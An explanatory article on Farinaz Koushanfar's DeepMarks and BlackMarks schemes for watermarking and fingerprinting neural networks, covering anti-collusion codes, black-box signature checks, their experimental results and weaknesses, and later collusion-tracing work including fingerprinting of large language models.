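# Farinaz Koushanfar's DeepMarks and BlackMarks: marking neural networks to trace copies and prove ownership

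## The problem: proving ownership of a model and finding who leaked it

DeepMarks and BlackMarks are methods for hiding identifying marks in neural networks, so that the owner of a network can recognise a stolen copy. Both come from the research group of Farinaz Koushanfar, a computer engineer at the University of California San Diego. DeepMarks, from 2018, puts a different mark in each customer's copy. BlackMarks, from 2019, lets an owner read a mark from a network's answers alone.

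Suppose an owner trains a network and licenses it to 31 customers, the number Chen, Rouhani and colleagues assumed in their 2019 *DeepMarks* experiments. Later the owner finds what looks like a copy online. The owner needs to know whether it is their network or a similar one that somebody else trained and, if it is theirs, which customer leaked it. Chen and colleagues tie the first question to proof of authorship and the second to digital rights management, meaning control over what buyers do with a copy after the sale.

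If all 31 copies carry the same mark, it can help prove authorship, but the owner can only guess who leaked the model, with one chance in 31 of naming the right customer. A mistake about authorship means claiming a rival's honest work, while a mistake about the leak means accusing an innocent customer.

Training a good network takes a great deal of computing and data, much of it private. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), who built one of the early marks, noted that selling trained networks can be lucrative, but that buyers can easily copy them and pass them on.

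### Weights, marks and tests

A neural network is a large set of numbers, its weights, arranged in layers. Training adjusts the weights until the network does its task well, such as sorting small photographs into ten classes. Anyone who has the weights and the layout of the layers has a working copy of the network.

A checksum of each customer's file can't identify a modified copy, because changing even one weight changes the checksum. Customers often change weights for legitimate reasons. They may fine-tune a network, which means training it a little further, usually on new data, to adapt it to a new job. They may also prune it, which means setting the smallest weights to zero so that it needs less memory and computation. A thief can do either to try to erase a mark, so the mark has to be part of the weights or the network's behaviour and survive both fine-tuning and pruning.

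Koushanfar's group borrows the terms "watermark" and "fingerprint" from the protection of films, images and circuit designs. A watermark is a hidden mark that is the same in every copy and shows who owns the work, while a fingerprint is one that differs in each copy and shows who received that copy. In DeepMarks, a fingerprint is always a mark the owner added, but many recent papers use the word for traits a network already has, such as the particular mistakes it makes.

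The owner needs some access to the suspect network to look for a mark. White-box checking means reading the weights, which is possible if somebody has posted the file. Black-box checking means sending inputs and looking only at the answers, which is all the owner can do if the copy runs on somebody else's server. Black-box marks rely on secret inputs, called key queries or triggers, to which the marked network gives answers the owner chose in advance.

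Marks also differ in how much information they hold. A zero-bit mark is only present or absent, while a multi-bit mark carries a string of zeros and ones that can encode an owner's signature or a customer's number. Telling 31 customers apart takes at least five bits, since four bits give only 16 combinations.

The owner reads a string of bits from the suspect network and compares it with the expected string. The share of bits that differ is the bit error rate (BER), so three wrong bits out of 30 give a BER of 10%. A network that never carried the mark should match only by chance, with a BER near 50%. If the bits are fair and independent, all 30 would match by luck about once in a billion tries. Real bits may not be, so the owner has to measure how often false matches occur, meaning how often an unmarked network or an innocent customer's copy passes the test.

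### Marks for neural networks by 2018

Yusuke Uchida and colleagues made the first watermark for neural networks, which they put in the weights. Training normally minimises the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. They added a second term to the loss that is small only when a calculation with a secret matrix turns the weights of a chosen layer into the owner's string of bits. The network can satisfy both terms because a large network has many sets of weights that do the task about equally well. According to Chen and colleagues, the mark survived pruning of up to 65% of the parameters. It is a multi-bit mark, but the owner needs the weights to read it.

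Three other teams, led by Yossi Adi, Erwan Le Merrer and Jialong Zhang, developed zero-bit, black-box marks by training a network to give chosen answers to a secret set of key queries. The owner sends those queries to a suspect network and declares a match if the number of expected answers passes a threshold. Adi's team used a backdoor as its mark, a hidden response that security researchers usually treat as a flaw, and found no noticeable effect on the network's ordinary work.

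Koushanfar's group entered the field with *DeepSigns*, a preprint from April 2018. In the 2019 version, published at the computer architecture conference ASPLOS, Rouhani, Chen and Koushanfar complained that earlier black-box marks led to many false alarms. They objected to using inputs near a decision boundary, where a small change flips the network's answer from one class to another. The complaint has some force against Le Merrer's method, which trains the marked network to answer correctly on inputs altered to fool it. Those inputs may never have fooled an unrelated network, which would then also answer correctly and pass the test. The complaint is weaker against a backdoor with arbitrary answers, since an unmarked network is unlikely to reproduce them.

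DeepSigns puts the mark in the activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes for each input, rather than in the weights. Rouhani and colleagues treat the activations in a layer as a set of clusters, one for each class the network recognises, and choose some to carry the signature. To read the signature, the owner computes sigmoid(μA), where μ contains the centres of the chosen clusters, A is a secret matrix of random numbers, and the sigmoid function maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Results above 0.5 count as ones and the rest as zeros. With s chosen clusters and N columns in A, the signature has s × N bits.

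Two extra terms in the loss embed the signature. One tightens the chosen clusters and pushes their centres away from those of the other clusters. The other penalises any mismatch between the owner's bits and the calculated bits. To check a suspect network, the owner runs a secret subset of the training data through it (about 1% in the experiments), averages the resulting activations, repeats the calculation and works out the bit error rate (BER). A BER of zero in any marked layer counts as a match.

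Rouhani and colleagues describe sending the secret inputs to a remote service and getting activations back, but a commercial service normally returns only the final answer. DeepSigns has a separate method for the final layer, because the answers there are discrete classes rather than continuous values. The group evidently did not think this solved the problem of reading a long string from answers, because a year later it described the method in *BlackMarks* (2019) as the first complete multi-bit watermarking framework for the black-box setting.

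In 2018, model owners lacked a multi-bit watermark that they could read from a model's answers. They also had no way to tell copies of a model apart. Chen, Rohani and Koushanfar (2018) wrote in *DeepMarks* that they knew of no earlier work on fingerprinting neural networks, and the existing watermarks all assumed a single user.

Running Uchida's method 31 times, with a different string for each customer, can identify the leaker as long as customers don't cooperate. Their copies all started from the same network, so several customers can average their weights and get a network that still does its job but carries a mixture of their marks. DeepMarks counters this attack, called collusion, by choosing strings so that the mixture points to the customers who made it.

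DeepMarks can tell customers apart, but the owner must get hold of the leaked network's weights. BlackMarks requires only the network's answers, but it is meant to show ownership rather than identify the customer who leaked it. If one of the 31 customers secretly sold access to the network through a website, the owner would want to both prove ownership and identify that customer from the answers alone.

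### From chips to networks

Koushanfar came to this problem from hardware. Many companies design chips but pay an outside factory, called a foundry, to make them. The foundry needs the full blueprint, and nothing in the blueprint stops it from making extra chips and selling them without the designer's permission. Koushanfar's *Hardware Metering* defines metering as the methods for tracking chips after manufacture. The basic step is to give each chip its own identity.

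If every chip has a unique number, a company can check for overproduction by looking for chips it didn't approve. Suppose it orders 10 million chips and the foundry secretly makes 2 million more. If the company keeps a list of the approved numbers, a randomly bought chip has a one-in-six chance of being off the list, and 20 random purchases would expose the foundry with a probability of about 97%. If the chips were identical, the company couldn't detect the extra ones no matter how many it bought.

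Alkabani and Koushanfar went beyond counting in *Active Hardware Metering for Intellectual Property Protection and Security* (2007), which described a scheme that lets designers lock each chip and disable it remotely. The scheme relies on tiny manufacturing variations that nobody can copy from one chip to another. "The chip itself provides the key," Koushanfar, then at Rice University, said in a news item, *Microchip fingerprints used to lock out chip pirates* (2008). In the same item, Koushanfar cited experts who think hardware piracy costs more than the better-known piracy of software. The full title of Koushanfar's *Provably Secure Active IC Metering Techniques for Piracy Avoidance* (2012) also included "digital rights management", a phrase that returned seven years later in the title of the DeepMarks conference paper.

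Neural networks lack two features that help protect chips. Chips from one production line naturally differ slightly, but copies of a weights file are identical, so the owner has to retrain each copy to make them differ. Marking a network also doesn't stop anyone who has the file from using it, whereas a locked chip won't work without its key. The mark helps only once the owner has found a suspect copy and has a way to test it.

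The technique for writing the mark also came from circuit design. Designing a circuit means solving a large problem with many acceptable solutions, so the designer can add private constraints that don't affect what the circuit does. If a rival's circuit satisfies all of them, it is unlikely to be a coincidence. Chen and colleagues say this kind of watermarking inspired DeepMarks, where the network's ordinary task is the first constraint on training and the customer's fingerprint is the second. They call it a multimedia technique, but the 2001 paper they cite is about protecting circuit designs. Miodrag Potkonjak and Igor Markov, who co-wrote that paper, also worked with Koushanfar on locking chips.

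Rouhani and colleagues argue that people typically regard a neural network as its builder's intellectual property because it is costly to design and train. A court might require more than cost and custom to establish ownership.

### Authorship and publication

DeepMarks exists in two versions. The 2018 preprint, subtitled "A Digital Fingerprinting Framework for Deep Neural Networks", is by Huili Chen, Bita Darvish Rouhani (printed as "Rohani") and Koushanfar. The 2019 version adds Cheng Fu and Jishen Zhao as authors, and appeared at the International Conference on Multimedia Retrieval (ICMR) in Ottawa that June. It also covers an attack that the preprint leaves out, in which a thief who knows the method overwrites the old fingerprint with a new one. BlackMarks is a preprint dated 31 March 2019.

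### What a good mark has to do

The group drew up a list of requirements for each method. Rouhani and colleagues have seven for watermarks. The DeepMarks preprint has ten for fingerprints, and the conference version has nine, having dropped the demand that a mark hold a large amount of information. The lists overlap heavily, and the main demands are these:

- The marked network is as accurate as the unmarked one.
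- The mark survives fine-tuning, pruning and attempts to overwrite it.
- The owner's test finds the mark when it is there, and very rarely produces a false match.
- Nobody without the owner's secrets can detect the mark.
- Adding and reading the mark takes little extra computing.
- Fingerprints must also differ for every customer, leave room for many customers, and still identify customers who combine their copies.

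Koushanfar's group wrote these lists and then graded its own methods against them. It reported that DeepSigns and DeepMarks met every requirement.

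## DeepMarks: a different code in the weights of each copy

DeepMarks puts the fingerprint into the weights through an extra term in the training loss, much as Uchida's team did with their watermark. It takes the fingerprint's bits from a family of codes that engineers had designed for tracing leaked pictures. Li, Wang and Barni (2021), in *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques*, describe DeepMarks as Uchida's algorithm with an anti-collusion code added.

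### The anti-collusion code

Customers can collude on pictures, as they can on networks, by averaging their copies pixel by pixel. *Anti-collusion fingerprinting for multimedia* (Trappe, Wu and colleagues, 2003) uses anti-collusion codes against this attack. Each customer gets a code word, a string of zeros and ones. The averaged copy reveals the logical AND of the colluders' words, which has a 1 only where every colluder's word has a 1. The designer picks the words so that no two groups of up to K customers have the same AND.

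The code is based on a balanced incomplete block design, written (v, k, 1). This is a set of v points arranged in blocks of k points each, so that every pair of points lies together in exactly one block. Each customer gets one block and a code word of v bits, with a 0 at each point of the block and a 1 everywhere else. There are v(v − 1)/2 pairs of points and each block contains k(k − 1)/2 of them, so the code can serve n = v(v − 1) / (k(k − 1)) customers.

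Liu, Trappe and colleagues (2005) prove in *Multimedia Fingerprinting Forensics for Traitor Tracing* that such a code can identify up to k − 1 colluders. Two blocks share at most one point, because no pair of points lies in more than one block. An innocent customer's codeword therefore has k zeros, and each colluder's codeword shares at most one of them. With k − 1 colluders, at least one of the innocent customer's zeros falls where the combined word has a 1, which clears the customer.

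The owner can therefore check each customer separately and rule out anyone who has a 0 where the combined word has a 1, which leaves only the colluders. This method doesn't work for every anti-collusion code. Cheng and Miao's *On Anti-Collusion Codes and Detection Algorithms for Multimedia Fingerprinting* gives a seven-word code that distinguishes every pair of colluders, but for one pair the method leaves four suspects. With a code like that, the owner has to compare the combined word with every possible group, which soon becomes impractical as groups get larger.

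Chen and colleagues illustrate the method with seven customers and a (7, 3, 1) design:

| User | Zeros at positions | Code word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 4 | 0010111 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 6 | 0101101 |
| 3 | 1, 5, 7 | 0111010 |
| 4 | 2, 3, 5 | 1001011 |
| 5 | 2, 6, 7 | 1011100 |
| 6 | 3, 4, 7 | 1100110 |
| 7 | 4, 5, 6 | 1110001 |

(Their printed version has a 1 as the second bit of user 4. It should be a 0, as it is in the same example in Liu and colleagues' book.)

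Suppose users 6 and 7 collude. The first two positions are the only ones where both have a 1, so their combined word is 1100000. Users 1, 2 and 3 are cleared because they have a 0 in position 1, and users 4 and 5 because they have a 0 in position 2, so no other pair could have produced this word.

Three colluders are too many for this code. Any three of users 4, 5, 6 and 7 produce the combined word 1000000, so the owner cannot tell which of the four possible trios colluded. Users 1, 2 and 3 together produce 0000000, which rules out no one.

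### Writing and reading the fingerprint

To write a code word into a network, the owner first replaces each 0 with −1, which gives the numbers b₁ to b_v. The owner also generates v secret vectors, u₁ to u_v, each of length one and all at right angles to each other. The customer's fingerprint is

f = b₁u₁ + b₂u₂ + … + b_v u_v.

The owner then takes the finished network and retrains it briefly for each customer, minimising

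L = L₀ + γ · MSE(f − Xw).

Here L₀ is the ordinary loss, MSE is the mean squared error, and γ sets how much the fingerprint counts (0.1 in the experiments). The vector w holds N numbers, which the owner gets by averaging the weights of one layer over its filters. The averaging preserves the mark if somebody reorders the layer's filters and adjusts the next layer to match, which would leave the network working the same. X is a random v × N matrix. The owner keeps the vectors u, X, the code and the choice of layer secret.

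Reading the mark reverses these steps:

1. The owner takes the weights of the marked layer from the suspect network, averages them to get w, and computes Xw, which should be close to f.
2. The owner multiplies the result by each vector u in turn. Since the vectors are at right angles, this recovers one score per bit, close to 1 or −1.
3. Scores above 0.85 become ones and all others become zeros.
4. The owner looks for a customer whose code word matches exactly or, failing that, a group of customers whose words combine to give the same bits.

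The threshold of 0.85 makes sense for merged copies, although 0 would be the natural dividing line between 1 and −1 in a single copy. Multiplying by X is linear, so averaging the weights also averages the scores. If c customers average their copies and m of them have −1 at some position, the score there is 1 − 2m/c. The score is 1 if nobody has −1, but a single −1 among five colluders lowers it to 0.6, which the owner reads as a 0. The owner therefore reads the logical AND of the colluders' bits. Without noise, this works for up to 13 colluders. A single −1 among 13 gives a score of 1 − 2/13, or about 0.846, which is just below the threshold, but among 14 it gives 0.857, which the owner would read as a 1.

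Real scores are noisy, and a true 1 is read as a 0 if its score drops by 0.15. Liu and colleagues warn that a fixed threshold makes errors under noise, which lead to wrong accusations, and they describe two more careful ways of reading the scores. Chen and colleagues knew of both but used a fixed threshold.

Rounding the scores also discards information. In the seven-user example, users 4, 5 and 6 leave the same bits as users 4, 5 and 7, but not the same scores. The score is 1/3 at a position where one of the three has −1, and −1/3 where two of them do. An owner who used the unrounded scores could tell these trios apart if the noise were low enough. Cheng and Miao recover some of the discarded information by also using the positions where every colluder has a 0.

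The scheme also assumes that colluders contribute equally. Cheng and Miao justify this by saying that no colluder wants to take a bigger risk than the others. But if a customer's copy makes up less than 7.5% of the average, the score stays above 0.85 wherever only that customer has −1, and the owner doesn't see the −1.

### What the experiments found

Chen and colleagues tested DeepMarks on two standard tasks, recognising handwritten digits (the MNIST data set) and sorting small photographs into ten classes (CIFAR-10). They used a (31, 6, 1) code, which serves 31 customers and should identify up to five colluders.

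The marks did not hurt accuracy. On CIFAR-10 the original network was 91.85% accurate and the marked one 92.03%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the extra loss term reduces overfitting, but the same retraining without a fingerprint gave 91.99%, so most of the small gain came from the extra training.

Koushanfar's team tested collusion by averaging the marked-layer weights of randomly chosen groups of customers. With up to five colluders, the owner identified all of them and nobody else, as the theory predicts. With larger groups the detection rate fell, and in the 2018 preprint it levelled off at 19.35%, or 6/31, the rate expected from picking six of the 31 customers at random.

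The preprint also reports results for a simpler scheme, in which each of 30 customers gets one of the vectors u as a fingerprint. The owner could still identify three colluders. With seven, the owner could not set a threshold that identified them all without also accusing an innocent customer.

Chen and colleagues gave 31 customers different Uchida marks and had three of them average their copies of the marked layer. The merged network was 92.18% accurate, so the attack did not reduce accuracy. The owner identified the colluders 3.84% of the time, compared with 100% with DeepMarks.

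That gap overstates the advantage of the code. Uchida's team had no procedure for tracing colluders, so Chen and colleagues supplied one that picks at random among all the groups that fit the averaged mark. If three customers averaged their copies, the owner could do better by naming the three whose strings best match the bits read from the result. Those bits should roughly follow the majority, so a colluder's random string should agree with them in about 75% of positions and an innocent customer's in about 50%. With 256-bit strings, that difference is eight standard deviations, so a designed code helps most when fewer bits are available.

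Chen and colleagues also tried to damage the marks in three other ways.

Every code word was still readable after pruning set 99% of the marked layer's weights to zero, though the networks had already lost accuracy by then. This result is hard to reconcile with the published details. According to the preprint, the marks are in the first convolutional layer, which in the digit network has 32 filters of nine weights each. Averaging over the filters leaves nine numbers, which can't in general meet 31 separate targets. Pruning 99% of the layer would also leave only about three nonzero weights. The layer or the averaging probably differed from the description, and the claim needs an independent check.

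**Overwriting.** Training in a new fingerprint with new secret matrices did not damage the original when the attacker chose a different layer. In the same layer, it caused a bit error rate of 6% on the digit network and 1% on CIFAR-10. An error rate of 6% means about two of the 31 bits are wrong, enough to defeat a rule that requires an exact match. For a single leaker, the owner could relax the rule and choose the nearest codeword. Any two codewords differ in ten positions, so this would still identify the right one with up to four errors. Colluders are harder to trace. When small groups overwrote the marked layer before averaging, the detection rate dropped sharply. An attacker who doesn't know which layer is marked could overwrite several. Chen and colleagues expect this would reduce accuracy, but they give no measurements.

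**Fine-tuning.** In the preprint, they retrained marked networks on the ordinary loss and could still identify up to five colluders. The conference version only simulates fine-tuning by adding random noise to the weights. The noise lowered accuracy before it damaged the mark. But noise is a poor substitute for fine-tuning, because retraining on a new task moves the weights in particular directions and keeps the network useful.

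### Scale and false matches

The main advantage of block designs is that they use fewer bits. Giving each of a million customers a separate vector u takes a million vectors. A (v, 6, 1) code, which can still identify up to five colluders, needs only about 5,500 bits for the same number of customers. Raising the limit to 20 colluders takes about 20,500 bits.

None of the codes in the experiments supports more customers than it has bits. The (31, 6, 1) code has 31 bits for 31 customers, and a smaller (13, 4, 1) code has 13 bits for 13. Chen and colleagues also list a (133, 11, 1) code, but the formula gives it 159.6 customers, so this must be a misprint. They probably meant (133, 12, 1), which again has exactly as many customers as bits. Liu and colleagues point out that with so few customers, it is simpler to give each one a word with a single 0 in a different place. For seven users, such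 a code needs no more bits than the block design, and without noise it identifies colluding groups of any size. Their small (16, 4, 1) design does save bits, since it supports 20 customers with 16 bits.

A large code may also not fit in one layer. A layer of 3 × 3 filters with 512 input channels has 4,608 numbers after averaging, too few for 5,500 bits, so the owner would have to spread the mark over several layers.

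Computing time is a bigger obstacle. Marking one copy takes 2.6% of the original training time for the CIFAR-10 network and 5.2% for the digit network, which Chen and colleagues call negligible. But the owner has to repeat the marking for every copy. Marking all 31 copies takes about 80% of the original training time for the CIFAR-10 network and about 160% for the digit network. At the CIFAR-10 rate, marking a million copies would take about 26,000 times as long as training the network.

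The reported false alarms involve innocent customers, not unrelated networks. If an unrelated network scores below 0.85 everywhere, the owner reads a string of zeros, and a large group of colluders can produce the same string. The owner would need a separate test to tell a network that a rival built independently from one made by merging many customers' copies.

Chen and colleagues tested only one form of collusion, averaging the copies' weights. Colluders could instead take each weight from a randomly chosen copy, or take whole layers from different copies. Chen and colleagues would get the suspect's weights by asking the suspect for the marked layer. This relies on the suspect's honesty and reveals which layer holds the mark.

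### Making merged copies useless

Later researchers kept the idea of tracing colluders but changed the codes or the way of reading them. *A Secure Fingerprinting Framework for Distributed Image Classification* (2022) reuses the block designs and the fixed threshold. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González (2023), in *Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes*, switched to Tardos codes, whose codewords are randomly generated. *BlackCATT* (2026) traces colluders through queries.

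Fei, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models*, read a 48-bit fingerprint from the pictures a network generates from a written description, instead of from its weights. They first showed that existing fingerprints of this kind fail under averaging. When two customers averaged their copies, the picture quality stayed the same, but the fingerprint matched each customer's in only about 75% of positions, below the 85% that Fei and colleagues require. With 20 colluders, the match fell below 60%.

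Fei and colleagues counter this by making merged copies generate worse pictures. Before handing over a network, the owner reorders, rescales and flips the signs of some of its parameters. These changes differ for each customer but cancel out within each copy, so its pictures stay the same. If two customers average their copies, they combine parameters that no longer correspond. With just two colluders, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares generated pictures with real ones and is lower for better pictures, rose from 23 to 79. The owner can also make each new copy without the retraining that would make DeepMarks impractical at scale.

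Fei and colleagues give two reasons for not using tracing codes. They doubt that fingerprints in image generators hold enough bits, and they object that tracing starts only after colluders have made their copy.

The shortage of bits does limit the scheme, because a 48-bit block design that can identify five colluders could serve at most 75 customers. But averaging copies doesn't erase the evidence. An innocent customer's random 48-bit string would reach a 75% match about once in 2,800 tries, so such a match would be a strong lead among 31 customers, but among 10,000, three or four innocent people would match equally well. The complaint about timing applies to every fingerprint, including their own when a single customer leaks a copy.

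Their defence may not stop a skilled colluder. Fei and colleagues argue that lining up two copies would take an astronomical number of guesses, but a colluder may not have to guess. The colluder might work out the reordering by running the same inputs through both copies and pairing the channels that respond alike, and work out the other changes by comparing the sizes and signs of the responses. Fei and colleagues tested merging copies by averaging and by three other rules, but didn't try to line the copies up first. If lining them up works, the colluders would have a good network with a weakened fingerprint, and the owner would still need a tracing code.

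## BlackMarks: checking a signature through a model's answers

A DeepMarks check requires the network's weights, which a thief who sells access to the network through a website has no reason to hand over. BlackMarks checks for the owner's signature using only the class the network returns for each input.

### How the keys carry the signature

A classifier's answer is a class, such as "dog" or "truck", so the owner first has to turn classes into bits. *BlackMarks* does this with the logits, the raw scores a network computes for each class before giving its answer. The owner averages the logits over images of each class, then divides the classes into two groups with k-means clustering, a standard method that groups nearby points. Answers in one group count as 0 and those in the other as 1.

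The rest takes five steps:

1. For each bit of the signature, the owner picks a random image from the matching group and a target class in the other group. The owner then alters the image slightly until the unmarked network puts it in the target class. This is a targeted adversarial attack, and the network's own weights show which pixels to change. The key's label is still the true class.
2. The owner makes ten times as many keys as the signature has bits, so 300 for a 30-bit signature.
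3. The owner fine-tunes the network on the keys, minimising L = L₀ + λ · H. Here L₀ is the ordinary loss, H is the Hamming distance (the number of bits that differ between the owner's signature and the network's answers), and λ sets how much H counts.
4. The owner keeps only keys that the marked network answers correctly and four unmarked networks get wrong. The four are the original network and three variants of it.
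5. To check a suspect, the owner sends it the keys, turns each answer into a bit and compares the result with the signature. Only a bit error rate of zero counts as a match.

Suppose the task is CIFAR-10, and clustering puts the four vehicle classes in group 0 and the six animal classes in group 1. One bit of the signature is a 1, so the owner takes a photograph of a dog, which the unmarked network classifies as a dog with 95% confidence. After the owner alters it, the network classifies it as a truck with 90% confidence. That answer gives a 0 instead of a 1, which adds one to H. Fine-tuning trains the network to classify the altered photograph as a dog again, which gives a 1. An answer of "cat" would also give a 1, because cats are in the same group.

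H changes only in whole steps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Most of the learning probably comes from the ordinary loss on the keys' labels or from a smooth substitute for H.

The signature is in the owner's choice of images, and isn't stored in the network the way a DeepMarks code word is stored in the weights. A person who saw the altered photograph would also call it a dog, and so would read a 1. The network learns to resist the particular alterations made to those images.

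### What the tests found

Koushanfar's team tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The signatures were 20 to 50 bits long. According to *BlackMarks*, marking left accuracy almost unchanged, and the owner could still read every bit after fine-tuning or after an attacker embedded a second mark. The signature also survived pruning of up to 95% of the weights on MNIST, 80% on CIFAR-10 and 90% on ImageNet.

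Labeling the keys with their true classes helps explain these results. The network only has to classify difficult images correctly, which is its ordinary task, so learning the keys need not interfere with the rest of its work. Damage to the network also leaves a bit intact as long as the answer stays in the right group.

Embedding took as little as 2.054% of the original training time. DeepMarks needs about the same for one copy, but a BlackMarks owner embeds the mark only once, because all customers get the same marked network.

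### Networks that match without a mark

The bit error rate of an unmarked network depends on how well alterations designed for the owner's network work on it, so the bits aren't like fair coin tosses. The rate is 100% if every alteration works and zero if none does.

Le Merrer's method, frontier stitching, has the same weakness. Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, point out that an unmarked network can score higher on that test simply because it has had adversarial training, a common defence in which a developer trains a network on altered images with their correct labels. With BlackMarks, an honest rival who made a network hard to fool in this way would also be training it to produce the owner's signature.

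Grouping the classes probably makes this worse. Clustering tends to put similar classes together, so a network that resists the alteration but misclassifies a dog as a cat still gives the owner's bit.

In the team's own tests, some unmarked networks came close to a false match. One unmarked ImageNet network had a bit error rate of 0.02, so it matched 49 of the 50 bits. If it had a 98% chance of matching each bit independently, it would match a whole 50-bit signature about 36% of the time. There were near misses on MNIST too. The CIFAR-10 results are hard to use because five of the six error rates listed for 30-bit signatures are impossible with 30 bits. They repeat the 20-bit values, so somebody probably copied the wrong row.

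The team knew that the alterations could work differently on other networks, and used the filter in step 4 to guard against this. The filter removes the worst keys. If the four test networks were a fair sample, a key that half of all unmarked networks would answer correctly would get through only once in 16 tries. But a key that one network in ten would answer correctly would get through about two times in three.

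The four networks are also an unrepresentative sample, because they are the network that the alterations were designed to fool and three of its variants. The keys are likely to work on them more often than on a rival's network. The filter also evaluates each key separately, while an adversarially trained network may resist most of them at once.

### Choosing a threshold

Requiring every bit to match guards against some false matches, but *BlackMarks* acknowledges that a single flipped bit also defeats a rightful owner's proof. A thief could exploit this without changing the model's weights. If the thief's website gave a random 2% of queries an answer from the wrong group, a 50-bit check would fail about 64% of the time, and customers would lose about two percentage points of accuracy.

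The owner could tolerate some errors, but would then need to know how many bits an unmarked network typically matches. Lukas and colleagues measured this for eleven marking schemes. For each scheme they generated 100 sets of keys, each with 100 bits, and tried them on 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 networks and 20 unmarked ImageNet networks. They fitted a normal distribution to the results and set the threshold so that an unmarked network would pass 5% of the time.

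| Scheme | CIFAR-10 threshold | ImageNet threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Adi and colleagues (backdoor with arbitrary labels) | 15.0% | 0.7% |
| Uchida and colleagues (mark in the weights) | 58.0% | 58.2% |
| Le Merrer and colleagues (frontier stitching) | 53.3% | 71.6% |
| BlackMarks | 62.3% | 80.7% |

BlackMarks had the highest threshold of all eleven schemes on both data sets. Uchida's figures are almost exactly what 100 fair coin tosses would give, with a standard deviation of five percentage points and a 5% cutoff at 58.2%. BlackMarks is far above that cutoff on ImageNet. Its figures are the highest that Lukas and colleagues found across several settings, so a careful owner might get a somewhat lower threshold.

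The low thresholds for Adi's backdoor suggest that the problem comes from using true classes as labels. Adi's team used random labels, and on ImageNet an unmarked network would match each one by chance about once in 1,000 tries.

An 81% threshold would have wrongly flagged the unmarked ImageNet network that matched 49 of 50 bits. A 5% false-match rate is also far too high for an accusation of theft, and a lower rate would require a higher threshold. Lukas and colleagues note that BlackMarks has no theoretical threshold, because it is hard to calculate how often altered images fool unrelated networks. The owner has to train or collect many unmarked networks to measure this, and the result depends on which networks they use. If adversarial training became more common, a threshold measured on ordinary networks would be too low.

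### One signature for each customer

*BlackMarks* names black-box fingerprinting as future work. The owner could extend the method by giving each customer a different signature, but would then have to build a separate set of keys from each signature and try every set on the suspect network. At 30 bits per customer, that takes 930 queries for 31 customers and 30 million for a million customers. Each set also adds another chance of a false match, and a network that was hard enough to fool would match all 31 signatures at once.

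Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González point out another drawback of using many queries. A suspect who recognises the queries can block them or train the network to answer them differently, so they cannot be used again. The two researchers proposed sending the same queries to every copy and giving each customer a different set of expected answers, so that one round of queries tests all the customers together.

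Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, share queries in a simpler way. Each mark pairs a natural-looking prompt with an unusual but sensible continuation. To choose the continuation, the owner skips the most likely next words, which together make up 80% of the probability, and picks at random from the next three. The owner then fine-tunes the model to give that answer. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model could hold 24,576 pairs without a significant drop in its benchmark scores.

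The owner puts each pair into a random selection of the copies. The main experiment used 2,048 copies and 2,048 pairs. Each pair had a 24.3% chance of going into any given copy, so each copy held about 500 pairs. To trace a leak, the owner tries all the pairs on the suspect model. Whenever it gives the expected answer, every copy that contains the pair gets a point, and the copy with the most points is the likely source. The copy of a customer who leaked alone would score about 500, and an innocent customer's copy would score about 120.

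The colluders in this experiment run their copies side by side instead of merging them, and compare the answers. When the copies disagree, the colluders give the majority's answer, give the minority's, or refuse to reply. Refusing hides every pair that only some of them have. But three colluders still have about 29 pairs in common, and if they answer those normally, each of them gets 29 points. An innocent customer would have only about seven of the 29. Nasery and colleagues found that tracing three colluders almost always succeeded with more than 2,048 pairs.

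They also proved that the method identifies at least one colluder with probability 1 − δ if the owner uses enough pairs. For N copies and up to K colluders, the number needed is of the order of

2ᴷ · Kᴷ⁺¹ · log(N/δ).

The proof assumes that colluders pass on any answer their copies agree on. The number of copies has little effect on the bound because it appears only inside the logarithm, but going from three colluders to five multiplies the bound by about 770. Nasery and colleagues reply that large groups are unlikely, since running five copies costs five times as much as running one.

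That reply doesn't cover colluders who average their weights, because the resulting single network takes no more compute to run than the original. Nasery and colleagues tested averaging only with an unmarked model, not with a copy that had different marks. In an equal mix with another version of Llama, 61% of 1,024 pairs survived.

### Why merging scrambles the answers

Averaging has a predictable effect on a DeepMarks code word because the owner reads it from the weights with a linear calculation. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González (2024) note in *Exploring Federated Learning Dynamics for Black-and-White-Box DNN Traitor Tracing* that averaging affects learned trigger answers in a more complex way. A network's answer depends on its weights through many nonlinear layers. Suppose one copy has learned to answer "ship" to a trigger and another has learned "frog". Averaging their weights halves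 each change, which may leave both too weak to produce either answer. The merged network may answer "horse", which is evidence against neither customer. It still performs its ordinary task well because both copies learned that task in much the same way.

*BlackCATT* (February 2026) measured this in federated learning, where many participants train a network together without sharing their data. A central server combines their updates and sends each participant a marked copy. With 20 participants, averaging two copies kept the accuracy high but destroyed most of the trigger answers. Pruning and fine-tuning did less damage.

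The scheme uses Tardos codes, which don't assume any particular method of collusion. For each trigger, the server secretly chooses a probability for each answer, then assigns answers to participants at random with those probabilities. When a suspect network gives an answer with probability p, each participant assigned that answer gains √((1 − p)/p) points and everyone else loses √(p/(1 − p)). If p is 10%, participants who match gain three points and the others lose a third of a point.

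An innocent participant's score has an expected value of zero, whatever p is, and a variance that grows by one with each query, so after 250 triggers the standard deviation is about 16 points. With the settings used for CIFAR-10, the accusation threshold is about 141 points, while a single leaker would score several hundred. This threshold should keep the chance of accusing a given innocent participant below one in a million.

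Colluders share the points between them, but at least one should still stand out if every answer the merged network gives matches an answer from one of their copies. This condition is called the marking assumption, and ordinary averaging breaks it.

BlackCATT trains the copies so that the assumption holds more often. While marking a copy, the server averages it with each of five other participants' copies in turn and checks the triggers on each mixture. An extra loss term is small when the mixture gives either participant's answers, so training favours copies whose mixtures remain traceable. The server also adjusts the trigger images so that smaller differences between copies produce different answers.

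By the end of training, this worked every time against two colluders in 100 random trials, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes. With five colluders, tracing failed 54% of the time on CIFAR-10 and never on CIFAR-100. The number of classes probably explains part of the difference, because with 100 possible answers a match is rarer and earns more points. However, the two tests also used different network designs.

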